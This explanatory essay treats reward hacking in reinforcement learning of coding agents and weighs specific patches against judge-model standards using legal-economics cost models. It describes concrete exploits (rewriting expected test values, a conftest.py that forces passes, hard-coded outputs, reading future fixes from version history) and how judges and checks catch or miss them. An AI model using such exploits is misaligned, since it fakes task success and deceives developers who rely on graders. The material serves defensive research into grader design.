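# Specific checks or a general standard: how to close loopholes in AI reward functions

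## What is a reward loophole, and what are the two ways to close one?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is the code, tests or model that scores an output, and a rollout is one attempt at a task. A reward loophole is a flaw in the grader or the task setup that lets the system score well without doing the intended task. Reward hacking means exploiting such a flaw, and an exploit is a particular way of doing so.

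Developers close loopholes in two main ways. They can wait for an exploit to appear, add a check that blocks it, and do the same for the next one. Or they can set a broad rule, such as "no manipulation of the grader", and have a person or a model decide whether a rollout broke it. Legislators face a similar choice in tax law, which includes both bans on particular avoidance schemes and general clauses against avoidance.

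### Why the grader rewards the wrong thing

Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way to build a training task for them. Developers find a public code repository with a bug that someone later fixed, restore the repository to its state before the fix, and give the agent the bug report. The grader is a set of tests that fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The agent earns the reward if the tests pass at the end.

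Passing the tests is only a stand-in for fixing the bug. The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* that "every verifier we can build is only a proxy for human intent." A wrong fix can pass because no test covers the case it gets wrong, and a correct fix can fail. In its own task collection, the team found tests that required a typo in the output and task descriptions that referred to private Slack discussions no agent could read.

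Training teaches a model to exploit gaps like these. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small coding model at Microsoft Research. The model attempted each task eight times, and the learning signal for each attempt was its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth passes because the model tampered with the tests, the eighth reward is about two and a half standard deviations above the group's mean. The formula doesn't account for how the reward was earned, so the update makes everything the model did in that attempt more likely, including the tampering.

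*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a model that learned during training to look up the future fix in the repository's version history, which the developers had left in place. The share of rollouts that accessed that history rose from about 5% at training step 10 to 99% by step 200, and the exploit added 0.30 to mean reward.

The difficulty is older than coding agents and more general. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition. Take a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy reward, which is what the grader pays. Write J for the total reward that a policy (a way of behaving) can expect. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

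J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the grader's score but leaves the designer worse off. In their example, a household robot has three rooms to clean, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

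That second proxy is an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that act at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Being unhackable is a demanding condition, because a pair counts as hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, even if training never finds it. Still, a designer who repairs a grader piece by piece should not expect to remove every reversal without arriving at the true reward itself.

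### An agent that rewrites its tests

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a date function that miscounts the days in leap years, and it earns its reward when the tests in the repository's test file pass. The agent leaves the function unchanged and edits the expected values in the test file to match the function's wrong output. The tests then pass even though the bug is still there.

Real agents exploit reward loopholes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose coding assistant met failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file". In a training environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the grader called a function named run_tests(). The model learned to define its own run_tests() in its answer, which then ran in place of the real one.

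Even in this simple case, it can be unclear what counts as reward hacking. Suppose the agent edits the test file and also fixes the bug. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, whatever the outcome. Wong and colleagues put correct solutions that also overwrite the tests in a separate category. Kim and colleagues point out that some edits are legitimate, since programmers routinely add tests for a bug they have just fixed, or update expected values when they change how a function behaves.

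### A patch, a property check and a general standard

The obvious repair is to make the test file read-only. This is a patch, meaning a check or change that blocks one observed exploit. Zhong and colleagues tried it, restoring any altered tests before scoring, and it helped most with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by modifying tests. It left other exploits open. The date agent could still write the function to return 366 whenever it receives the exact dates in the test, or to return an object that compares as equal to anything.

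A patch for one exploit can leave a very similar one open. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark made from real GitHub bugs, resets the listed test files before grading. But *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can add a new file, conftest.py, which the test-running program loads automatically. Nine lines in that file are enough to change every test result to a pass.

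For a property check, the designer instead looks for a condition that a whole class of exploits must violate, and tests that condition mechanically. For the date agent, the condition might be that the verdict depends only on the agent's changes to the source code and on tests it never touched. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, built such a check at Alibaba. Their grader extracts the agent's source changes, applies only those to a fresh copy of the original environment, and then brings in held-out tests and runs them. Rewritten tests, altered packages and background processes stay behind in the agent's workspace, and so do tricks of that type that nobody has thought of yet. *AuraForge* (2026) uses much the same arrangement for tests of software security.

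The protection depends on how the condition is written. A fresh environment does not by itself stop the conftest.py trick, because the file is part of the submission. The designer has to add that nothing in the submission may alter how the test results are recorded. Some other exploits would get past any such condition. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader gave zero to all twenty planted attacks and full marks to five unusual but legitimate submissions. The benchmark's designers still concede that no grader based on running tests can stop code that branches on its inputs, as the code with the hard-coded 366 does. If the agent downloads the published fix, the replayed code also passes the tests, because it is correct. Zhao and colleagues treat that as a separate failure, solution leakage, and search the rollout's record of actions for it.

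A general standard is a broad prohibition that takes judgment to apply. In training, that judgment usually comes from a judge model, a language model that reads the output and decides whether it broke the standard. For example, Wong and colleagues wrote a judge prompt that defines reward hacking as manipulating the evaluation to appear successful, describes how the grader works without revealing the loophole, and warns the judge not to trust the response's own explanations. The judge returns a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge, aiming to flag no more than 5% of honest responses.

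As worded, this standard covers the rewritten tests, the planted conftest.py and the hard-coded 366, even if nobody listed them in advance. How many hacks it catches depends on the judge model. With the same prompt, Qwen3-235B caught 67% of the hacks in held-out coding examples, and Kimi K2.5 caught 87%. Both figures were measured before any training against the judge, so the model under training had not yet had a chance to adapt.

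### Breadth is not the same as timing

"Specific or general?" runs two questions together. One is how much conduct a prohibition covers. The other is when its content gets settled: before the rollout, by the designer, or afterwards, by whoever judges the case. The legal economist Louis Kaplow drew this distinction for law in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), where a rule has its content fixed before people act and a standard receives it later, whatever the level of detail. Applied to the date agent, the two questions give four possibilities:

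| | Content fixed before the rollout | Content decided case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Patch: the test file is read-only | A judge decides whether an edit weakened an existing test |
| Broad | Property check: fresh environment, tests the agent never touched | General standard: "no manipulation of the grader" |

The property check is a third option, besides a list of banned tricks and a judge. It is broad, but applying it takes no more judgment than checking a file permission.

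Some narrow prohibitions still need a judge. Kim and colleagues reviewed their model's rollouts against a list of 17 coded behaviours, several of which concern weakening or skipping tests. Search rules first flagged 546 of 2,499 rollouts for suspicious commands or edits. Comparing files can't settle whether a changed assertion hides a bug or reflects a legitimate new behaviour, so a judge model then read the bug report, the agent's changes and the reference fix. The review upheld 31 of the 546 flagged rollouts, or 5.7%.

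Those rules were deliberately over-inclusive because a judge would review every hit, so the figure doesn't show how well mechanical checks work in general. It does illustrate how a search for suspicious patterns differs from a property check. Ordinary debugging with version history matches the pattern as readily as cheating does, whereas a property check is useful only if honest work satisfies its condition and the targeted cheating cannot. A designer who can find such a condition has little reason to debate whether to use a list of checks or a judge. No such condition is obvious for detecting a fix that handles only the reported example, so in that case the designer does have to choose between them.

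### Where a prohibition can sit

A designer can put a prohibition in the environment, in the reward calculation or in the instructions to the model.

A designer can close a loophole in the environment by making the exploit impossible or useless, for example by making test files read-only or deleting future commits from the version history. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of software upgrades, disables web search for its agents and blocks sites from which they could download the finished code. A general standard is hard to enforce this way, because a file permission can't be defined in terms of a broad concept like "manipulation".

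Closing a loophole in the reward calculation leaves the exploit working but removes its reward. In some runs, Wong and colleagues subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer; in others, they dropped the flagged rollout from the update. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. In the earlier example of seven honest failures and one cheat, all eight rollouts would then score zero, giving the cheat no advantage over the failures. During the MiMo training run, the developers also fixed weaknesses in the environment that audits of rollouts had revealed.

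Instructions are the easiest place to close a loophole, but also the weakest, because they work only as far as the model follows them. They can be as narrow as "do not modify the tests" or as broad as a ban on all unintended behaviour. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested five models on puzzle games with planted loopholes. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it.

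### Three tests

The comparison between approaches turns on how much cheating gets through, what the approach costs, and how easily a model can game it.

It is hard to measure how much cheating gets through, because only recognised cheating can be counted. The MiMo-V2.6 developers report that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training, but this figure would exclude any exploit their grader failed to recognise. Planted loopholes, such as those of Roth and colleagues, avoid this problem because the environment records each use, but they provide no information about loopholes nobody planted.

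Closing loopholes takes engineers' time and computing, and it can penalise honest work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged into 114 environment repositories for one training run. A false positive, honest work wrongly flagged as an exploit, teaches the model to avoid something it should have done. Mechanical measures can also hinder honest work. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents entirely, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, where seeing the tests legitimately helps.

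How easily a check can be gamed is different from how much gaming it misses today. A check can catch nearly every exploit a model currently uses and still fail once training has rewarded the model for finding what the check misses. The Qwen Team rate graders on a similar set of three qualities: whether they can be used at scale, how much of the designer's intent they capture, and whether they hold up as the model under training gets stronger. In their assessment, most existing graders manage two of the three. Unit tests are easy to scale and fairly robust but capture little of the intent. Model judges are also easy to scale and capture more of the intent, but they become unreliable as the model under training gets stronger. Expert human reviewers do well on everything except scale.

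## What does each approach cost to write and to apply?

Legal economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, and much of their reasoning applies to graders. A legislature that wants to keep poisons out of the water supply can list the forbidden substances in advance, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Kaplow calls the list a rule and the general ban a standard, and his 1992 article compares their costs.

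### Writing, reading and applying a law

A law takes effort when the legislature writes it, when people work out what it requires of them, and when a court applies it. A rule takes more effort to write, because someone has to find out which substances are dangerous and in what amounts. With a standard, the legislature can skip that research, at least for the moment. But then each factory owner has to study her own waste and guess how a court would judge it, and the court has to hear evidence on a question that a list would have settled.

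A legislature writes a rule once, but the rule saves effort in every case it covers, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often the conduct occurs. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Thousands of small businesses dispose of them, few could work out the effects of disposal for themselves, and it would be wasteful for each to try, so the legislature should specify the permitted methods in advance. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, most of the situations a rule would cover may never arise, so a standard takes less work overall.

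Rules also tend to change behaviour more than standards do. People who can easily check whether something is allowed are less likely to avoid something harmless out of caution, or to do something harmful because they think nobody will mind.

The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, divides the model into cases. In the simplest one, nobody consults the law before acting, so the legislature compares the one-time cost of writing the rule with the cost of a court hearing multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If people would pay for legal advice under both a rule and a standard, the legislature includes their fees too. If they would look up a rule but not a standard, it also counts the accidents that better-informed people avoid as a benefit of the rule.

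Posner's simplest case is the closest to training. A model learns from the rewards and doesn't consult any law unless the designer puts the prohibition in its instructions. The cost of interpretation therefore mostly drops out, leaving the costs of writing and applying the prohibition. Applying it costs more than in law because a grader scores every rollout, while courts see only a small fraction of what people do. Kaplow notes that an activity can be very common even where reported cases are few.

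### How much detail to include

Kaplow, who separates a law's level of detail from when its content is decided, argues that the common view of rules as crude and standards as subtle holds only if judges have unlimited time. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, nobody commissions many expert studies. Tax codes and safety regulations, which are rules, draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if it were simply asked how much tax a person ought to pay.

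This matters for the usual complaint that rules are over- and under-inclusive. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that doesn't conflict with its purpose, and under-inclusive when it permits conduct that does. Making the test file read-only in the leap-year example has both faults. It stops the agent from adding a legitimate test, and it still lets the agent write code that returns 366 only for the dates in the test.

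Those faults arise because the patch is simple, though, not because the designer set it in advance. A more elaborate check could let agents add tests while blocking changes to existing expected values. A judge model that saw only the final code, with no record of what the agent did, could easily be cruder than such a check.

Detail also adds work, and it matters who has to do it. Kaplow's example is a complicated set of rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry such loads, so they never read the rules. The companies that carry them regularly do read the rules, and the effort is worthwhile for them. But if a court has to draw the fine distinctions, it must do so in every case it hears, including those where the detail changed nobody's behaviour. A grader, like the court, has to apply the detail every time, so a judge prompt that calls for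 a careful inquiry into each altered assertion adds work to grading honest rollouts as well as dishonest ones.

### Three ways to ground a pilot

Kaplow says that several of his points about cost appeared in two earlier works. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner applied economics to the question of how precise laws should be. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver based his list of costs loosely on theirs and applied it to the rules that government agencies write.

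Diver imagines an official who has to decide when airline pilots should retire. The official wants a pilot to stop flying once the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver offers three drafts of the rule. The first grounds every pilot at 60, the second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", and the third consists of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

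He judges them by three qualities. A *transparent* rule uses words whose meaning everyone agrees on, an *accessible* one is easy to apply to a particular case, and a *congruent* one produces the results its author wanted. The age limit is transparent but grounds many pilots who should still be flying. Readers will interpret "unreasonable risk" very differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to use.

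Adding exceptions doesn't solve the official's problem. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague, and one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes tests something that has little to do with flying. Developers who want to let agents make "legitimate" edits to the tests have the same problem.

Diver sorts the costs into four groups: how far people comply, how many cases the rule gets wrong, what it costs to write and what it costs to apply. He also separates two kinds of mistake. A *misspecification* is an error in the rule's content, so the rule gives the wrong answer even when officials follow it exactly. A *misapplication* happens when the content is sound but vague, and whoever applies it gets the case wrong. Making a rule more precise may only replace misapplications with misspecifications. A patch fails mainly through misspecification, while a judge model fails mainly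 through misapplication.

There is some evidence that heavy caseloads push agencies towards precise rules. Diver compared how four federal agencies set penalties, and the one with the largest caseload, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the most transparent standard. Four agencies is a small sample, but the pattern fits Kaplow's argument about frequency. Diver adds that agencies are pushed towards flexible or intricate formulas instead when mistakes are particularly serious.

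Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by giving a sample of people a set of hypothetical cases and recording how often they agree with each other, how often they agree with the rule's author, and how long they take. He regarded this as an expensive proxy. With judge models, the experiment is fairly cheap. A developer can run several judges over the same few hundred labelled rollouts and record how often they agree with each other and with the labels, and how many tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers charge for) each judge used.

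### The break-even point

Kaplow's argument about frequency fits in one line. Let F be the cost of creating a prohibition, c the cost of applying it to one case, and n the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when

F_rule + n × c_rule < F_standard + n × c_standard.

If the rule costs more to create and less to apply, rearranging gives the break-even number of cases:

n > (F_rule − F_standard) / (c_standard − c_rule).

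The extra cost of creating the rule goes on top, and the saving per case goes underneath. A large n therefore favours the rule.

In this formula the rule and the standard cover the same ground, and a single patch doesn't cover the same ground as "no manipulation of the grader". A fair comparison sets the standard against k patches, where k is the number of exploits that need blocking. If each patch costs f to write and p to run on one rollout, the patches are cheaper when

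k × f + n × k × p < F_standard + n × c_standard.

For a training run of known size, this gives the largest number of patches that still costs less than the judge:

k < (F_standard + n × c_standard) / (f + n × p).

Suppose the team behind the date agent faces these costs, which are invented for illustration. An engineer's hour costs $150. Writing a patch and testing it on honest solutions takes eight hours, or $1,200, and running it costs a hundredth of a cent per rollout. Writing a judge prompt, labelling examples and choosing a cut-off takes 40 hours, or $6,000. Each judge call reads 20,000 tokens at 50 cents per million, so it costs one cent. The training run has 1,000 steps with 1,000 rollouts each, so n is one million.

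The judge then costs $6,000 + $10,000 = $16,000. One patch costs $1,200 + $100 = $1,300. Twelve patches cost $15,600 and are slightly cheaper than the judge, while thirteen cost $16,900 and are more expensive. The same prices give a break-even size for any number of patches:

| Patches needed | Cost to write them | Patches are cheaper than the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6,000 | at any number of rollouts |
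| 10 | $12,000 | above about 670,000 rollouts |
| 20 | $24,000 | above 2.25 million rollouts |
| 40 | $48,000 | above 7 million rollouts |
| 100 | $120,000 | never |

The last row is "never" because running 100 small checks on a rollout costs as much as one judge call, and the checks also cost far more to write.

The result is sensitive to the price of a judge call. At ten cents, for a stronger judge or longer rollouts, the team could write 81 patches before the judge became the cheaper choice. At a tenth of a cent, it could write only five. Every fall in the price of language models therefore shifts the balance towards the standard, which has no close parallel in a court system. A large run may also need more than twelve patches. Avalon-M1 had hundreds of environment fixes, though not all of them were necessarily patches against exploits.

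A property check covers a whole class of exploits for one creation cost. Suppose the fresh-environment check takes 60 hours to build, or $9,000, and costs a tenth of a cent per rollout to run. Over the million rollouts it would cost $10,000, less than either the judge or eight patches. It would break even with the judge at about 330,000 rollouts, though it still wouldn't catch the hard-coded 366. Kaplow's argument is strongest here, because the check costs a lot to write and very little to apply, and there are a great many cases to apply it to.

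### Adding the cost of mistakes

So far the cheapest option would be to have no check at all. The sum also has to include the exploits that get through and the honest rollouts that lose their reward. In Diver's vocabulary these are the costs of under- and over-inclusiveness. If M is the number of exploits that earn a reward, at a cost of a each, and P is the number of false positives, at a cost of b each, then

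total cost = F + n × c + a × M + b × P.

Wong and colleagues' better judge caught 87% of hacks, with a target of flagging at most 5% of honest responses. If we take these as plausible rates and suppose that 2% of the million rollouts are exploits, the judge would miss 2,600 of the 20,000 exploits and, at the full 5%, wrongly flag 49,000 of the 980,000 honest rollouts. False positives would outnumber missed exploits by almost 19 to 1 because honest rollouts are so much more common.

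Suppose also that the twelve patches catch 70% of the exploits and wrongly flag one honest rollout in a thousand. They would then miss 6,000 exploits and produce 980 false positives. If a missed exploit costs $1 and a false positive costs 10 cents, the two options compare as follows.

| | Twelve patches | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and applying | $15,600 | $16,000 |
| Missed exploits | $6,000 | $2,600 |
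| False positives | about $100 | $4,900 |
| Total | about $21,700 | $23,500 |

The patches are still cheaper, but the margin is small and depends on how much a false positive and a missed exploit each cost. If a false positive did as much damage as a missed exploit, the judge's false positives alone would cost $49,000. If a false positive did almost no damage, perhaps because the developers drop flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, the judge would be cheaper.

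The table also uses a fixed number of missed exploits. This is the weakest assumption in the calculation, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common.

### When rare cases become common

Kaplow's formula favors rules for training. A run can contain millions of rollouts, all scored by the same grader on similar tasks, so even a check that takes a lot of work to write adds very little work per rollout. Based on that formula alone, designers would write lists of specific checks and not use judge models.

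Kaplow's argument depends on how often each particular kind of case arises, rather than on the total number of cases. He points out that courts hear a great many negligence disputes, but some arise from situations so unusual that nobody would have written a rule for them in advance. Likewise, a million rollouts can contain one exploit used 15,000 times and fifty others used once or twice each. If each missed instance costs $1, a $1,300 patch is worth writing for the common exploit, which would otherwise cost $15,000, but not for one that occurs twice.

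In law, a rare case usually stays rare, but in training a rare exploit can spread very quickly. Leaving an obscure chemical out of the rules doesn't greatly increase the number of people who dispose of it. The version-history exploit in Arctic-SWE, however, spread to nearly every rollout within 200 steps. With 1,000 rollouts per step, an exploit that common would cost the date agent's team almost $1,000 per step, so two steps of delay would cost more than writing the patch. Even if the team were right that a patch wasn't worth writing while the exploit was rare, that calculation would be badly wrong a few hundred steps later.

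A misspecified patch is more dangerous than its share of missed exploits suggests, partly because an exploit that the list of checks doesn't cover succeeds every time, so training consistently rewards it. If a judge misses 13% of exploits more or less at random, each kind of exploit still fails most of the time. The judge would lose this advantage if a model trained against it found the kinds of exploit it regularly misses, which may happen.

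The growth of k matters even more for the comparison. The break-even formula favours rules because the designer pays the creation cost once, but if blocking each exploit leads the model to another, the designer keeps paying it. If a new exploit appears every 50,000 rollouts, each $1,200 patch adds 2.4 cents per rollout, more than the judge's one cent, and a longer run doesn't reduce that. Leaving aside the cost of running the patches, rules are cheaper over a long run only if new exploits appear less than once every 120,000 rollouts (f divided by c_standard). A large n therefore favours rules when k levels off, but not when k grows in proportion to n.

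However, a patch written for one run can stay in place for the next, so n should count every rollout that the grader will ever score. A given environment may also run out of new exploits, in which case a team that keeps patching will eventually have a nearly complete list of patches that takes almost no effort to apply.

Kaplow noticed that his argument weakens when people are looking for gaps. In areas such as tax evasion, he writes, greater detail in advance may be a problem because it makes the law easier to evade, and some uncertainty may even be desirable. He gives this only a few sentences. Most of his analysis concerns people who want to know what the law requires so they can decide whether to comply, and that description doesn't fit training against a grader well.

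### Can a standard be bent by the people it governs?

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) adds a cost that Kaplow's model leaves out. Kaplow assumed that the regulator could find out what compliance costs each party, but in the 2014 model only the party knows.

Their example is a regulator that must decide how much capital banks have to hold as a cushion against losses. Holding more capital makes the banking system safer, but it is cheap for some banks and expensive for others. The public benefit is greater than the cost to the first group and less than the cost to the second. The regulator would like only the low-cost banks to hold more, but it has to set one requirement for everyone. Under a rule, it sets the requirement in advance, based on its best guess. Under a standard, it tells the banks to take due care, watches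 how much capital they choose to hold, and then sets the requirement.

A regulator that watches what banks do before setting a requirement can learn something about their costs from their choices. This helps most when the regulator is very unsure what the right requirement is. But banks that guess wrong will have wasted money or will have to adjust later.

A single dominant bank can influence the outcome alone, unlike any one of many small banks. It holds little capital at first, and if raising more later would be expensive enough, the regulator does better to accept the shortfall than to insist on more capital. A rule prevents this because the requirement is already fixed. This advantage is narrow, however, because Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement, which leaves out the kind of rule avoidance that Weisbach analysed in 1999.

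A training run resembles the single dominant bank in that one model produces every rollout, but it differs in its incentives. The bank accepts a worse position today to get a laxer requirement tomorrow. Standard reinforcement learning credits each rollout with its own reward, so it gives a model no incentive to sacrifice reward in one rollout to influence how the developers set the judge's cut-off for later ones. A model would have to foresee the developers' reaction and have some other reason to influence it.

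The regulator's side of the comparison applies better to AI training. Suppose a team discovers at step 600 that its judge has been approving a dubious habit since step 100. It can go back to an earlier copy of the model and train again, or it can decide that the habit isn't so bad. The longer the run has gone on, the more training the team would have to repeat, and the more tempting it is to relax the standard. A check in place from the start would have spared the team that choice, but only if someone had thought of the habit in time.

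### The number nobody knows

Several of the inputs are easy to find, such as the cost of engineers and the price of tokens. The number of undiscovered exploits and the damage each will do are harder to estimate.

Eric Posner raised this objection against Kaplow's model in general. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature needs to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, and the probability of an accident with and without legal advice, among other things. If it pays for studies that supply all these numbers, it also learns what the law should say and might as well write the rule. If it relies on cheaper estimates, it first has to decide how much effort to put into them, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. He adds that real courts and legislatures don't behave as the model describes and mostly imitate earlier law. He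 accepts that such models can still help identify what matters, even when nobody can fill in the numbers.

The objection applies to k, the number of exploits. A team that has searched its environment well enough to count the exploits has already found them and can write the patches. Without that search, the team can only guess k, and the guess can change which approach it picks. In the worked example, the list is the better choice at any scale if there are five exploits, but at no scale if there are a hundred.

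Kaplow's remarks about courts suggest a way to reduce guesswork. He asks why a legal system should wait years for a suitable case before settling an open question, when a study at the outset might teach it more than the few cases that happen to arrive. A training team can do the equivalent by attacking its own grader before the run begins. The search takes engineering time whether or not it finds anything, but an exploit found at that stage hasn't yet earned any reward. The search also gives the team its first evidence about k, although engineers working for a few days may not find what a model finds over a million attempts.

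## Does blocking one exploit stop the cheating or move it elsewhere?

The number of patches a grader needs depends on what the model does after each one. If the model goes back to doing the task honestly, one patch is enough. If it switches to another exploit that the grader still rewards (displacement), the team has to write a second patch and possibly many more.

### Why a similar exploit probably pays too

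The model used the blocked exploit because it earned reward. The patch usually leaves in place the flaw that made the exploit possible, such as a test file that checks only three dates, and other behaviour can take advantage of it. In a well-known example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one. They add rules for blue, red and black vases, but the robot keeps rushing because rushing still gets the work done sooner.

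AI safety researchers call the tendency of a blocked exploit to be replaced by a similar one the nearest unblocked strategy problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives three conditions for it. The system must be searching for any strategy that meets its goal, so that it looks for another when one is blocked. The setting must be too complex for anyone to list every strategy similar to the blocked one. The designer must also lack a complete definition of success. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square works just like it. Chess is complex enough, but it fails the third condition because winning is exactly defined, so nobody has to patch the definition. A coding task graded by a handful of tests meets all three.

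The entry compares this with people who obey only the letter of the law. When a law bans a profitable scheme, people often switch to a close variant that barely complies, a pattern familiar to tax authorities.

For a model in training, "nearest" doesn't have to mean similar code. Training can reinforce only what turns up in a rollout, so the nearest exploit is the one the model is most likely to try by chance. If it tries an exploit with probability q in each rollout, the chance of seeing that exploit at least once in n rollouts is

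1 − (1 − q)^n.

In the date agent's run of a million rollouts, an exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per rollout is almost certain to appear, while one with a probability of one in ten million has about a 10% chance. A longer run is therefore more likely to produce rare exploits. An exploit's probability per rollout can also rise during training as related behaviour becomes more common.

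The exploit also has to earn more reward than the alternatives. Suppose a patch stops the date agent from editing tests, and its next exploit works in 25% of attempts. On easy tasks, where honest attempts might succeed 40% of the time, training will tend to favour honest work and the cheating may end. On hard tasks, where they might succeed only 5% of the time, training will tend to favour the next exploit, so the patch can displace the cheating.

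### Eurisko and the changing tournament rules

An early example comes from the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of ships within a fixed budget, following hundreds of pages of rules. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a fleet that his program Eurisko had developed over some 10,000 simulated battles. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it won easily.

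Each fleet had to keep its fuel tenders, or supply ships, away from the fighting. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that a damaged ship at the front could swap places with a fresh one from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed such swaps, but players had made them only in desperation. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules so that a swap took time. By Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole gave a fleet an advantage if its damaged ships sank themselves, because they would otherwise have made it less agile.

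The organisers had announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too short in the first year, but by then Eurisko had learned principles general enough to apply to the new rules. It won again, and the organisers said they would end the tournament if it entered and won a third time.

This was one program in one game, and Lenat helped it considerably by checking its results each morning and removing mistakes. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. The case also mixes loopholes that had been there all along with loopholes that the new rules created. A patch to a grader can also create new loopholes, because it is more code that the designer can get wrong.

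### What the hackability theorem does and doesn't rule out

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that almost every grader ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. This can look like proof that blocking one exploit will always move the cheating to another.

The simplest version of the argument uses policies that toss a coin before they start. Suppose there is no reversal and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. Let π_λ be the policy that follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π earns the same proxy reward as some mixture π_α, and the same true reward as some mixture π_β. If α is smaller than β, pick a δ halfway between them. Then

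J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π_δ) and J_true(π) > J_true(π_δ),

which is a reversal. If α is larger than β, the same step gives a reversal in the other direction. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The full proof also covers policies that don't start with a coin toss. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. The same result holds when only policies that score close to the top are considered. If the policies are instead limited to a finite list, such as all those that never act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a proxy with no reversals that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This proof doesn't guarantee that a designer's own grader is one of these proxies.

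Patching can still be useful, because training may never find the reversal, and the reversal may do little harm. Under the theorem, a reversal between two almost equally good policies counts as much as one that rewards tampering. So does a reversal in which excellent behaviour scores badly, although training is unlikely to produce that behaviour. In the researchers' example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend limiting the available policies as one way to prevent hacking, and making a test file read-only is one such limit.

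### Blocking two exploit families out of three

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used a coding model with 14 billion parameters to test whether training finds the remaining exploits. The model saw programming problems without their tests, and its grader ran an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. One let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything, another let it end the test program early, and the third involved the conftest.py file. A separate, complete set of tests measured whether the solutions worked. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed grader and less than 0.1 on the complete tests.

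Hacking became established after about 164 steps, when it made up at least a quarter of solutions in two consecutive evaluations. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, the researchers made several copies of the model and continued training each one with a different grader. They didn't tell the copies that anything had changed.

In three of the copies, blocking two exploit families and leaving the third open mostly changed the kind of cheating rather than the amount. Sixty steps later, the open family alone accounted for 61%, 54% or 49% of solutions, depending on which family it was. These rates are all higher than the 40% at which the copies started, and not far below the 65% that hacking approached in the original run. The open family made up between 85% and 91% of all hacks in each copy.

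The researchers also measured how well the model could recognise an exploit. They showed it a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed grader but failed the task. For each one, they asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it got past the grader. They scored the model by the share of solutions for which judge models rated all three answers highly. The score was 0.74 when the researchers made the copies.

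With all three exploit families blocked, the score was still 0.73 at the end. The score measures the ability to explain an exploit, so it does not show whether this copy returned to honest work or found a fourth way to cheat.

The researchers trained another copy of the model on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and then to 3%, while the recognition score hardly changed. After 80 steps of this training, they brought back the flawed grader. Hacking became established again in 22 steps, compared with 164 when training from scratch.

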